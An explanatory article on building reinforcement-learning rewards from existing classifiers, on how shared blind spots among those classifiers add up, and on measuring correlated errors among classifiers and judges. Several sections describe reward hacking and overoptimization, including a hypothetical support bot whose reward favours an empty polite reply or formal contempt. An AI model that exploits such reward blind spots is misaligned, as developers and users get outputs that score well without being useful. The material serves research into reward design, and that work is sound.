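# Building Reward Functions from Ready-Made Classifiers That Share Blind Spots

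## What it means to build a reward from existing classifiers

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a scoring program gives each reply a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly scored replies more likely. Some developers build a new scoring program, usually by asking people which of two replies they prefer and training a second model to predict their answers. Others assemble one from existing classifiers, such as a toxicity detector built for moderating comments or a tool that flags claims a source document does not support. An assembled reward is cheaper to build and easier to examine part by part. It also inherits the mistakes of its classifiers, and classifiers that come from the same data or the same base model may make the same mistakes. The reward's reliability depends largely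 on whether those mistakes cancel out or add up.

### Reinforcement learning from a reward

The model in training is called the policy. For a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible reply y. In each training step, the algorithm takes a batch of prompts, samples replies from the policy, computes the reward r(x, y) of each reply, and changes the policy's parameters to favor replies that scored better than expected. To set the expected score, proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses an additional model that predicts the reward, while group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several replies to the same prompt and uses their average reward. A reward function built from ready-made classifiers normally stays frozen during training.

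Without a brake, this process can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the subject, give the standard objective:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over replies that the current policy writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The coefficient β controls the size of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the policy is now 20 times more likely than the starting model to write a given reply, the log ratio for that reply is about 3, and with β = 0.2 the penalty is about 0.6.

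The policy that maximizes this objective gives each reply a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If a classifier scores one kind of reply 0.5 too high, again with β = 0.2, the optimal policy makes those replies exp(2.5), or about 12, times as likely as they should be relative to correctly scored ones. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, but an error that would be a nuisance in a moderation filter can still be much more serious in a training target.

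Best-of-K selection is a simpler way to use the same reward. The developer draws K replies from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest reward. This requires no training, but every answer requires K generations, and the strength of the selection depends on K. The usual formula for its KL divergence from the original model is log K − (K − 1)/K, which gives about 1.8 for K = 16 and 5.9 for K = 1,000. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites later work showing that this formula is only an upper bound. Reinforcement learning typically moves the model much further from the original. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when there was no penalty, whereas for best-of-K it grows roughly with log K.

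### Why developers reuse classifiers

Human feedback is slow and costs money. For *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues paid workers $1.65 per question for feedback on a question-answering task, and each question took about six minutes. At that rate, feedback on 10,000 questions would cost $16,500 and take about 1,000 hours. A classifier can score every reply during training, or even every sentence.

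General preference data may also teach a specific property poorly. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) cites earlier findings that preference datasets often overlook factual errors, even when annotators were told to consider them. A narrow classifier at least makes the target property explicit. Using classifiers can also reduce the number of labeled examples needed. In *Text Detoxification*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models to rewrite toxic sentences using only 20% of the human-written rewrites in their dataset. The rest of the training used a reward that added a toxicity classifier's score to a similarity score from a ready-made sentence encoder. They trained the toxicity classifier themselves, so the reward was only partly ready-made.

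The other attraction is that a developer can inspect the parts, change their weights, or replace one without rebuilding the rest. Wu and colleagues offer indirect support for this. Their annotators agreed more often on specific kinds of error than on which of two answers was better overall, and changing the weights on separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness produced noticeably different policies. However, they had built those three models for the task, whereas a ready-made classifier comes with someone else's training texts and definition of the property.

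In a separate experiment on toxicity, the same paper gives an early and very clear example of reuse. Wu and colleagues took their reward from Perspective, an online service that scores text from 0 (non-toxic) to 1 (toxic) using a model trained on millions of annotated examples from online platforms. They trained GPT-2 large, a small language model by later standards, on prompts from a collection known to draw out toxic continuations. In one version, the reward was 1 minus the Perspective score of the whole continuation. In another, they called the service after every sentence and rewarded the sentence by how much it lowered the score.

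They then sampled four continuations per prompt and recorded the worst toxicity score among them. The average worst score fell from 0.192 for the untrained model to 0.130 with the whole-text reward and 0.081 with the sentence-by-sentence reward. With the sentence-by-sentence reward, the text stayed about as fluent as before, as measured by how well a larger model could predict it. This shows that a policy can learn from a classifier nobody designed for training. It is weaker evidence that people would judge the text less toxic, because the reward and the reported toxicity scores came from the same kind of measurement. More recent work sometimes separates the two. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026), for example, describes a detoxification experiment that used one existing hate-speech detector as the reward and a different classifier for evaluation.

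Rewards with several ready-made parts are now easy to assemble. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, took five frozen scorers from Hugging Face, a public repository of models, and combined two or three at a time in a weighted sum. Two are ordinary classifiers, one that separates humorous from non-humorous text and one that detects summaries that are unfaithful to their source. The other three are reward models that other developers had trained on human preferences for harmlessness, helpfulness and good summaries. The policy was Llama 2 7B, trained with PPO and a KL coefficient of 0.2. The prompt included the weights of the sum so that one policy could learn many trade-offs.

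When a classifier is used as a reward, its label may not describe the behavior it rewards. Lee and colleagues note that the humor score in practice rewards brief, casual replies over long explanatory ones, although a developer who read only the classifier's name would expect it to reward jokes. Their instructions to the policy also describe humor as keeping it "brief and casual".

Classifiers with different names and stated purposes can also share most of their history. The harmlessness and helpfulness scorers are both GPT-2 large models trained on parts of HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons between replies. Developers have used HH-RLHF to train more than 501 public reward models, according to *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026).

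### Reward hacking and overoptimization

Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting its errors instead of doing the task better. It requires no intention from the policy, because training makes high-scoring replies more common whether they are good or flawed. Wang and colleagues list familiar results in language models, including needless length, agreement with whatever the user believes, and "politeness inflation".

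Lee and colleagues saw something similar in one of the methods they compared with their own. They took replies that each method had already produced and scored them again with harmlessness and helpfulness models that had not been used in training. Their own method stayed ahead. Another method, which fine-tunes a model on replies labeled with their reward values, had done well on the original scorers but did far worse on the new ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that it had fitted those particular scorers rather than the qualities they were meant to measure. The check did not cover humor, the quality whose score seems furthest from what its name describes.

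Overoptimization is the stage of training at which a higher reward no longer means better outputs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it with a substitute for human judgment. They treated one large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the "gold" standard, used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. Then they optimized policies against the smaller models and watched the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

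- best-of-K selection: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data, and this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. For best-of-K, setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence, the gain is zero. Larger reward models and more training data improved the gold scores.

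The policy's gold score at a given divergence from the starting model was about the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping the training early. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings. If it holds, the penalty limits the damage a bad reward can do but does not improve the reward.

Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy can score just as well on new prompts, but the score no longer reflects what people wanted. Testing on held-out prompts will therefore not reveal the problem if the test uses the same reward.

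The curves come from single reward models, each trained to imitate the gold model. The classifiers in a ready-made reward were not trained to predict overall quality. Such a reward seems likely to produce the same rise and fall, but there is no reason to expect the same constants.

### Ensembles and composite rewards

Using several classifiers can be safer than using one because some may correct another's mistakes, but whether they do depends on what they measure.

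An ensemble is a set of models that estimate the same property. Suppose three toxicity detectors score an insult at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The average is 0.6, so the insult still scores above the midpoint even though one detector missed it. Ye and colleagues use a stricter version. They take two existing measures of whether a summary agrees with its source, one that compares the meaning of sentences and one that tests whether the source implies the summary. When the measures disagree about which of two summaries is more accurate, they discard the pair, then train directly on the remaining pairs without reinforcement learning. This removes pairs that one measure ranks wrongly, unless the other makes the same mistake.

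A composite reward combines classifiers that measure different properties. If its only toxicity detector scores the insult at 0.1, a detector of unsupported claims can't correct that score. The second detector's score may be accurate, since an insult can be free of false claims. In a weighted sum, that accurate score even helps the insulting reply, because points for one property offset points lost on another. Adding properties makes the reward cover more, but each property still depends on a single classifier.

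Many real rewards fall somewhere between these cases because properties overlap. Toxicity and politeness differ, but most insults are both toxic and impolite, so a politeness classifier might catch an insult that the toxicity detector missed. Whether it does depends on how similar the two classifiers' errors are. The evidence on this comes mostly from ensembles of reward models and panels of language-model judges. It applies best to the overlapping parts of a composite reward, and hardly at all to properties that only one component measures.

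### The customer-support example

In a hypothetical example, a company trains a policy to answer customers' questions from its help pages. The reward is the sum of three scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better. The scores come from a toxicity detector, a detector of claims that the help pages do not support, and a politeness classifier. A customer who bought a kettle on March 12 asks how long she has to return it. The table gives invented scores for three replies.

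| Reply | Non-toxic | Supported | Polite | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You can return it unopened within 30 days, so by April 11." | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 2.76 |
| "Thank you so much for reaching out! We truly value your question and are always happy to help." | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 2.95 |
| "The return period is 30 days, as any customer capable of reading the policy would have ascertained." | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 2.79 |

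Best-of-K selection among these three would return the second reply, which gives the customer no information. Every classifier judged that reply correctly, since it is not toxic, contains no claim that the help pages contradict, and is courteous. Usefulness is an unmeasured property, meaning one that matters to the customer but that no component classifier was built to detect. The useful reply even loses score for being useful, because the detector of unsupported claims can mark down any statement of fact.

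The third reply has a different fault. It is rude, so the politeness classifier should have penalized it, as should a toxicity detector whose training labels covered insults. Neither did, perhaps because their training data contained plenty of crude abuse but very little contempt in formal language. This is a shared blind spot, a kind of output that several component classifiers score wrongly in the same direction.

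We can tell the two faults apart by imagining a careful person applying each classifier's labeling instructions. That person would pass the empty reply on all three counts but mark the rude one as impolite. Better detectors of toxicity, support and politeness would still rank the empty reply highest, so the company needs some measure of whether the customer got an answer. For the rude reply, a better politeness classifier could be enough, or another one that does not share the blind spot. A classifier trained on the same comments might well pass it again.

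Both faults can lead to reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, lists "under-investment in unmeasured quality dimensions" as a form of reward hacking. The combined reward gives the empty reply the wrong score even though each classifier scores it correctly.

A real customer-service system gives some idea of how much the choice of properties in a reward matters. In *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained models at ByteDance in two rounds of reinforcement learning. Their scorers were language-model judges and a purpose-built detector of false or unsupported statements, so this is evidence about composite rewards in general, not about ready-made parts. The first-round reward covered dialogue quality, compliance with company policy and correct tool use, but did not measure false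 or unsupported statements. During that round, their strongest model's dialogue quality rose from 3.81 to 4.25 on a five-point scale, while the share of its replies with false or unsupported statements fell only from 43.9% to 38.1%. The original model's share was 23.7%, and most of the increase came from supervised training before the first round.

The second round added penalties for such statements and for risky promises, along with limits on length and format. The share then fell from 38.6% to 19.7%. Because several things changed at once, the whole drop cannot be attributed to the new detector. The reward and the benchmark also used the same detection method, which agreed with human experts in 82.6% of cases. Some of the improvement may therefore come from cases that the detector gets wrong.

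## Choosing the classifiers and finding out what they share

A classifier's lineage is the training data, labels and base model used to make it. Lineage partly determines whether a second politeness classifier would catch the rude reply about the return period. Model cards and papers usually record at least some of this information, so a developer can check it before spending anything on training.

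### What to find out about each candidate

A classifier's labeling instructions are a better guide to what it detects than its name, and they may differ from the published definition. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that the labeling instructions let annotators mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone. A policy trained on Perspective's scores therefore learns from a broader notion of toxicity than the one Jigsaw published.

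The developer also needs to know what kind of text the classifier learned from and how much it differs from what the policy will write. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, gives an idea of how much this matters. Jigsaw's Perspective missed 20.9% of the hateful texts in Civil Comments, a set of reader comments that Jigsaw had used in one of its own competitions. It missed 75.4% of those in ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements that are often hateful without containing a slur.

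Some of that difference comes from the cutoff above which a text counts as hateful, but a reward normally uses the raw score, so a fairer measure is how often a hateful text scores higher than a harmless one. This also fell, from about 97% to 83%. A language model's replies are probably more like ToxiGen than like angry reader comments.

A text's length can matter as much as its style. According to work cited in Hartmann and Tonneau's review, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its published documentation omits. If a policy writes replies of several paragraphs, such a limit leaves most of each reply unscored.

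Finding out who did the labeling is often harder. Jigsaw did not document its annotators' demographics or its labeling procedures. These details can change what a classifier learns. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on moderation, describes a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues that linked annotators' ratings to their attitudes. The more racist an annotator's beliefs, the less often that person marked anti-Black language as toxic, and the more often they marked African American English that way.

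Finally, the developer should record each classifier's base model and exact version. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of prompts, with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way. Perspective will shut down on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no help with migration. A classifier that the developer can download and freeze avoids both problems.

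### The same labeled data

A classifier learns whatever predicts the label in its training set. If the word "gay" appears mostly in abusive comments, any classifier trained on those comments is likely to treat the word as a sign of abuse, whatever its architecture. In HateXplain, another public dataset, the 2025 audit found that 85% of the sentences containing neutral words for marginalized groups were labeled as hate.

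Several common detectors were trained on Jigsaw's data. Jigsaw built Perspective partly through a collaboration with Wikimedia on Wikipedia comments, and later released labeled comments for three public competitions. Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues call the most used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on the data from all three. Averaging the two would combine detectors that have different makers and code but were trained on labels largely from the same source.

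Their documented errors are also similar. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. Later studies found that it flags African American English and reclaimed slurs too often and misses hate speech that depends on background knowledge. Detoxify's documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent, and that it may be biased against vulnerable minorities. If a reward used both detectors, neither could reliably correct the other's errors of this kind, and the policy would probably learn to avoid the flagged words altogether.

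*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) measured how errors correlate when different algorithms learn from the same dataset. On California housing prices, every pair of models had positively correlated errors. On small photographs, closely related algorithms made similar errors, but logistic regression had only weak to moderate correlations with the rest. The test closest to a ready-made text classifier used eight language models fine-tuned to label financial news as positive, negative or neutral. Correlations were more widespread among these than among the image models, which Li and colleagues think is because all eight are transformers with similar structures. They trained on only 900 news examples and did not try to maximize accuracy, so the correlations among finished products could be higher or lower.

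Training two classifiers on separate halves of one dataset does little to reduce the errors they share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, built small classifiers that read the internal activations of 15 open-weight language models and judge whether a statement is true. When they trained the two members of a pair on separate halves of the data, the error correlation fell by 0.043 for one type of classifier and did not fall for the other. This makes sense, since both halves contain the same kinds of statement with labels from the same source.

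### The same labeling rules or labeling model

Classifiers trained on datasets with no text in common can still make the same mistake. In 2019, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five separately annotated Twitter datasets. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that all five rated African American English as abusive substantially more often than Standard American English.

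The review also covers an experiment by Sap and colleagues from the same year, which suggests that the instructions were part of the cause. When annotators were told the likely dialect of a tweet, they became significantly less likely to call it offensive. Annotators who aren't told this will tend to make the same mistake, even in separate projects. Models trained on the resulting labels were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive.

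Classifiers can also come to share errors more directly, when one model labels the data used to train another. Researchers have used Perspective scores as training labels for other toxicity datasets and detectors. Where Perspective scores a kind of text wrongly, the new detector learns the same error. Researchers then often tested the new detectors against Perspective's scores or against benchmarks that Perspective had labeled. Hartmann and colleagues note that such tests hide inherited errors, because the reference labels contain the same errors. A developer who sees two detectors do well on a benchmark should therefore find out who or what labeled it.

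Newer detectors such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take their definition of harm from a written prompt. This gives the developer control, but it also makes it easy to create a shared blind spot. If the prompt mentions slurs and threats but not sarcasm, both detectors may let sarcasm through, even though different companies trained them.

### The same base model

A base model turns each input into a list of numbers, and a classifier built on top can use only the information that those numbers preserve. If the base model gives two images almost the same numbers, a simple classifier will usually give them almost the same score. Fine-tuning also changes the base model and can recover some distinctions if classifying the training examples correctly requires them.

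The clearest real case comes from image generation. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) audits four image scorers and reports that three of them use CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Those three are the LAION aesthetic predictor, PickScore and HPSv2. The fourth, ImageReward, uses a different encoder, BLIP.

The three CLIP scorers have separate sources of labels, but a developer who combined them would still rely on only one encoder. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) explains that the LAION predictor is a linear formula applied to CLIP's output and ignores the prompt. According to *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), PickScore was trained on users' choices among more than 500,000 generated images, and HPSv2 was trained on 798,000 human preferences.

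Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a blind spot that such scorers might share. They collected 202 pairs of generated images, each with one clean image and one with visible defects, such as distorted or duplicated objects. They checked which image each of eight existing scorers scored higher, counting a tie as half right. HPSv2 was right 53% of the time and the LAION predictor 42%, so neither was clearly better than chance. ImageReward, which uses a different encoder, reached 68%.

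The lowest result, 39%, came from MANIQA, an image-quality model that does not use CLIP, so CLIP alone does not explain the errors. Grounding DINO, an object detector, gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs. It was not built to judge whether an object looks physically plausible, so the defects are a property it does not measure, whereas they are a blind spot for a scorer meant to predict which image people like. Hong and colleagues report how often each scorer was wrong, but not whether the scorers were wrong on the same pairs, so the results do not show how much of the problem comes from the encoder.

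There is also evidence that scorers with the same encoder can differ in useful ways. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) found noticeable biases in brightness, composition and color in both HPSv2 and PickScore, and the two suited different image generators. An ensemble that averaged the choices of several scorers was more resistant to reward hacking. Labels and training images also bias scorers. The LAION predictor gives anime and casual snapshots unusually high scores, which the *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) attributes to training images from communities that share AI-generated pictures.

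Li and colleagues also studied common base models. They fine-tuned the same base models for several different tasks and compared average error rates. Classifiers built on two versions of a base model called VGG made fewer errors than those built on two versions of ResNet, whichever image dataset they used. This shows that the quality of a base model carries over to the classifiers built on it, but it does not show that those classifiers make errors on the same inputs, which is what matters when their scores go into one reward. Experiments with ensembles of reward models address that question more directly, and they found that separate pretraining helped more than separate fine-tuning alone.

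### How often language models make the same mistakes

The largest study of shared errors examined general language models' answers to exam questions, so it is indirect evidence about classifiers that score replies. It is still relevant because developers now build many classifiers and judges from such models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 350 models, using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a benchmark run at Stanford.

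Two good models will often agree because both are right. To exclude this kind of agreement, Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and measured how often they picked the same wrong answer. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, models choosing randomly among them would agree a third of the time, but the average pair agreed 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

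Almost every pair of models exceeded the random rate, but even models with nothing in common probably would, because some wrong options are much more plausible than others.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which features of a pair of models are associated with higher agreement. The table gives the predicted change in agreement, in percentage points. The accuracy row combines three of their coefficients to give the change when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

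| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | not available |
| Both models more accurate | +5.0 | +13.6 |
| Share of variation explained by the full regression | 34% | 61% |

Models of similar size also agreed more often on Hugging Face. On Helm, the models' accuracy predicted agreement much better than whether they had the same developer. Someone who replaces two weak classifiers with two strong ones from different companies may therefore get fewer errors, but the two strong classifiers may share a larger proportion of the errors that remain.

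The study does not establish why accurate models agree more on their errors. Kim and colleagues suggest that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so better models tend to choose the same near miss. They also cite research showing that different language models develop similar internal representations. Mistakes in the answer key could contribute too, because two models that both give the right answer would then be counted as making the same error. The distinction matters for a reward because a policy can exploit a near miss that every classifier accepts, while an error in the answer key does no harm outside the benchmark.

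In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions on a scale from 1 to 10. This test is closer to how a reward works because the models gave scores. Kim and colleagues compared the scores with their own ratings of 450 résumé–job pairs. The errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Having the same developer raised the correlation by only 0.02, too little to distinguish from chance. Part of the 0.65 may come from the human ratings, because if a person rated a résumé too generously, every model would seem too harsh on it.

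Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer too. The developer should therefore trace the policy's lineage as well as the classifiers'. A classifier built from the same base model as the policy may accept the mistakes the policy is most likely to make.

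A smaller example comes from forecasting, with models from three developers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and the other two pairs had correlations of 0.75 and 0.74. Some outcomes had probably been in the models' training data, but the average correlation barely changed when Spiro left out the 154 most suspicious questions.

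These numbers overstate how alike the models are, because both models' errors are calculated from the same outcome. Two forecasters who always answer close to 50%, with small unrelated differences, will both be about 50 percentage points too low when an event happens and about 50 too high when it does not. Their errors will be almost perfectly correlated even though neither knows anything about the events. Spiro's more convincing evidence of a common bias is that all three models overestimated how likely the events were, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias.

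### What lineage cannot tell

Classifiers from different makers can fail in the same way without any documented connection. In their 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues tested Perspective and services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. When they swapped the names of groups in otherwise identical sentences, words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score in every service. All five services also had trouble with implicit hate. On ToxiGen, Microsoft's service missed 63.9% of the hateful texts and Perspective missed 75.4%. Those figures add up to 139.3%, so the two services must have missed at least 39.3% of the hateful texts in common. The overlap could be as high as 63.9%, and finding the exact figure would require comparing the results text by text.

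These companies disclose so little that nobody outside them can say whether common training data is the cause. Only Amazon had stated what type of model it used. Kim and colleagues also found that, on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Agreement that close strongly suggests a common origin, but a developer who relied on documentation would have counted the models as independent. A blank entry in a lineage record should therefore count as possible overlap.

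Choosing classifiers with different origins also gives only limited protection against shared blind spots. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that all members of an ensemble may respond to the same misleading feature, whoever made them. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing classifiers built on different model families instead of the same family reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With their second type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. They also cite a panel of nine language-model judges that provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

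The small gain makes sense because joint errors depend on accuracy as well as correlation. Suppose two classifiers each wrongly accept 20% of false statements. If their errors were unrelated, 4% of false statements would get past both. That share rises to 9.8% with an error correlation of 0.36, and to 8.2% with 0.26. A second classifier with a different lineage can easily lose this advantage by being a little less accurate than the one it replaces. Lineage is most useful for deciding which pairs to test first and which kinds of text to test them on.

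### A lineage table for the customer-support example

The table shows what the company might find out about its three classifiers. All the entries are invented.

| | Toxicity detector | Unsupported-claims detector | Politeness classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What labelers marked | Insults, slurs and threats | Sentences in a summary that the article does not support | Comments that a reader would find discourteous |
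| Training text | 200,000 comments from news sites | 30,000 summaries of news articles | 40,000 comments from the same news sites |
| Source of labels | Crowd workers | A language model, with human checks on 5% | Crowd workers, who saw mainly comments that the toxicity detector had scored high |
| Base model | Encoder A | Not documented | Encoder A |
| Version | Downloaded and frozen | Hosted service, may change | Downloaded and frozen |
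| Distance from the policy's replies | Large: short, often angry comments | Moderate: factual prose, but about news | Large: short, often angry comments |

The toxicity detector and the politeness classifier have the most in common. They share an encoder and a source of comments, and the toxicity detector also influenced which comments the politeness labelers saw. Contemptuous comments in formal language would have scored low on toxicity, so few of them would have reached the labelers. The politeness classifier therefore had little chance to learn that a phrase like "any customer capable of reading the policy" is an insult.

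A better candidate would be a politeness classifier with a different encoder, trained on customer-service emails labeled by experienced support staff. The company should still test it on a few dozen rude but formally worded replies before relying on it.

A language model supplied the labels for the unsupported-claims detector, and the company does not yet know which model. If the policy was built from the same one, the detector may have learned to accept the kinds of false claim that the policy tends to make. The company should ask the vendor before training starts, and meanwhile check a sample of the policy's claims against the help pages by hand.

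## When errors cancel and when they add up

Suppose the customer-support company replaces its single politeness classifier with four and averages their scores. Most of the classifiers' mistakes cancel if they are unrelated, but if all four misread the same contemptuous reply, the average score is wrong too. A few short formulas show how much protection remains, depending on how correlated the errors are and how the reward combines the scores.

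### Averaging classifiers of the same property

Let J classifiers score the same property on the same scale. Each classifier's error is its score minus the score the reply deserves, and the error of the average score is the average of the J errors. Assume that each error has mean zero and variance s² over the replies. Let r be the correlation between two different classifiers' errors, averaged over all pairs.

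The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. Here there are J variances of s² each, and J(J − 1) ordered pairs with an average covariance of r·s². Taking the average instead of the sum divides the result by J²:

variance of the mean error = [J·s² + J(J − 1)·r·s²] / J² = s² · (1/J + ((J − 1)/J) · r)

With four classifiers and r = 0, the variance is 0.25s², so the typical error (the standard deviation) is half that of a single classifier. With r = 0.5, the variance is (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5)s² = 0.625s², and the typical error is only 21% lower than that of a single classifier.

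The effective number of classifiers is the number n of uncorrelated classifiers for which s²/n equals this variance. Solving for n gives

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)·r)

Four classifiers with r = 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 4/2.5 = 1.6 uncorrelated ones. As the number of classifiers J grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/r.

| Classifiers averaged | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
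|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Ceiling | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.25 |

Averaging four classifiers whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 reduces error more than averaging twenty whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. A developer with a fixed budget will usually gain more from one classifier that makes different errors than from several similar ones.

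The formula uses the correlation between the classifiers' errors, not between their scores. Two accurate politeness classifiers give similar scores because both respond to politeness, and that agreement is not a problem. To measure the errors, the developer needs some replies whose correct scores are known.

The formula also assumes that the classifiers are equally accurate. Suppose one has an error variance of s², another has 4s², and their errors are uncorrelated. Their average has an error variance of (1 + 4)s²/4 = 1.25s², so it is worse than the better classifier alone.

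An error that is the same for every reply matters little when the scores are used to pick the best one. If all four classifiers score every reply 0.1 too high, the same reply still ranks first. But if all four score only contemptuous replies 0.1 too high, a different reply can rank first, and averaging the scores will not remove the error.

### How many independent votes a panel provides

The best measurements of effective numbers come from panels of language-model judges, not from ready-made classifiers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two explanations. Each item had labels from 100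 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when its label differed from the most common human one.

On MNLI, the main dataset, the average error correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. Kohli also simulated the accuracy of a majority vote in which each judge kept its own error rates on easier and harder items but made its errors independently.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
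|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes from nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

The panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of what independent judges would have achieved by voting, and on two datasets it did worse than its best member. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Five judges already provided 1.96 effective votes on average, so the last four added very little.

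More complex ways of combining the votes barely helped. The standard Dawid–Skene method infers each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes. Another method weights each judge by its accuracy, which requires the human labels. Across these datasets and a fourth dataset of paired replies, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap. A third method, which chose weights from the measured correlations, closed 21% on the paired replies but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

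Some of the shared errors are debatable. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and 22 had no label that half the people supported. But ambiguity doesn't explain everything, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli also estimated that ten human labels per item would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. People make mistakes together on hard items too, but apparently less often than these models do.

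Larger panels give similar results. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges on items from the same three sources and found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They also compared the spread of the judges' votes with the spread of human labels, a measure on which a panel scores higher if it reflects real disagreement. On this measure, the panel was equivalent to 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people, depending on the dataset. They estimate that an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to no more than about 4 people.

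Their check on reader comments from Civil Comments is closer to a toxicity reward. There, a different panel's errors were about as varied as those of 2.8 people. This figure doesn't measure the panel's accuracy.

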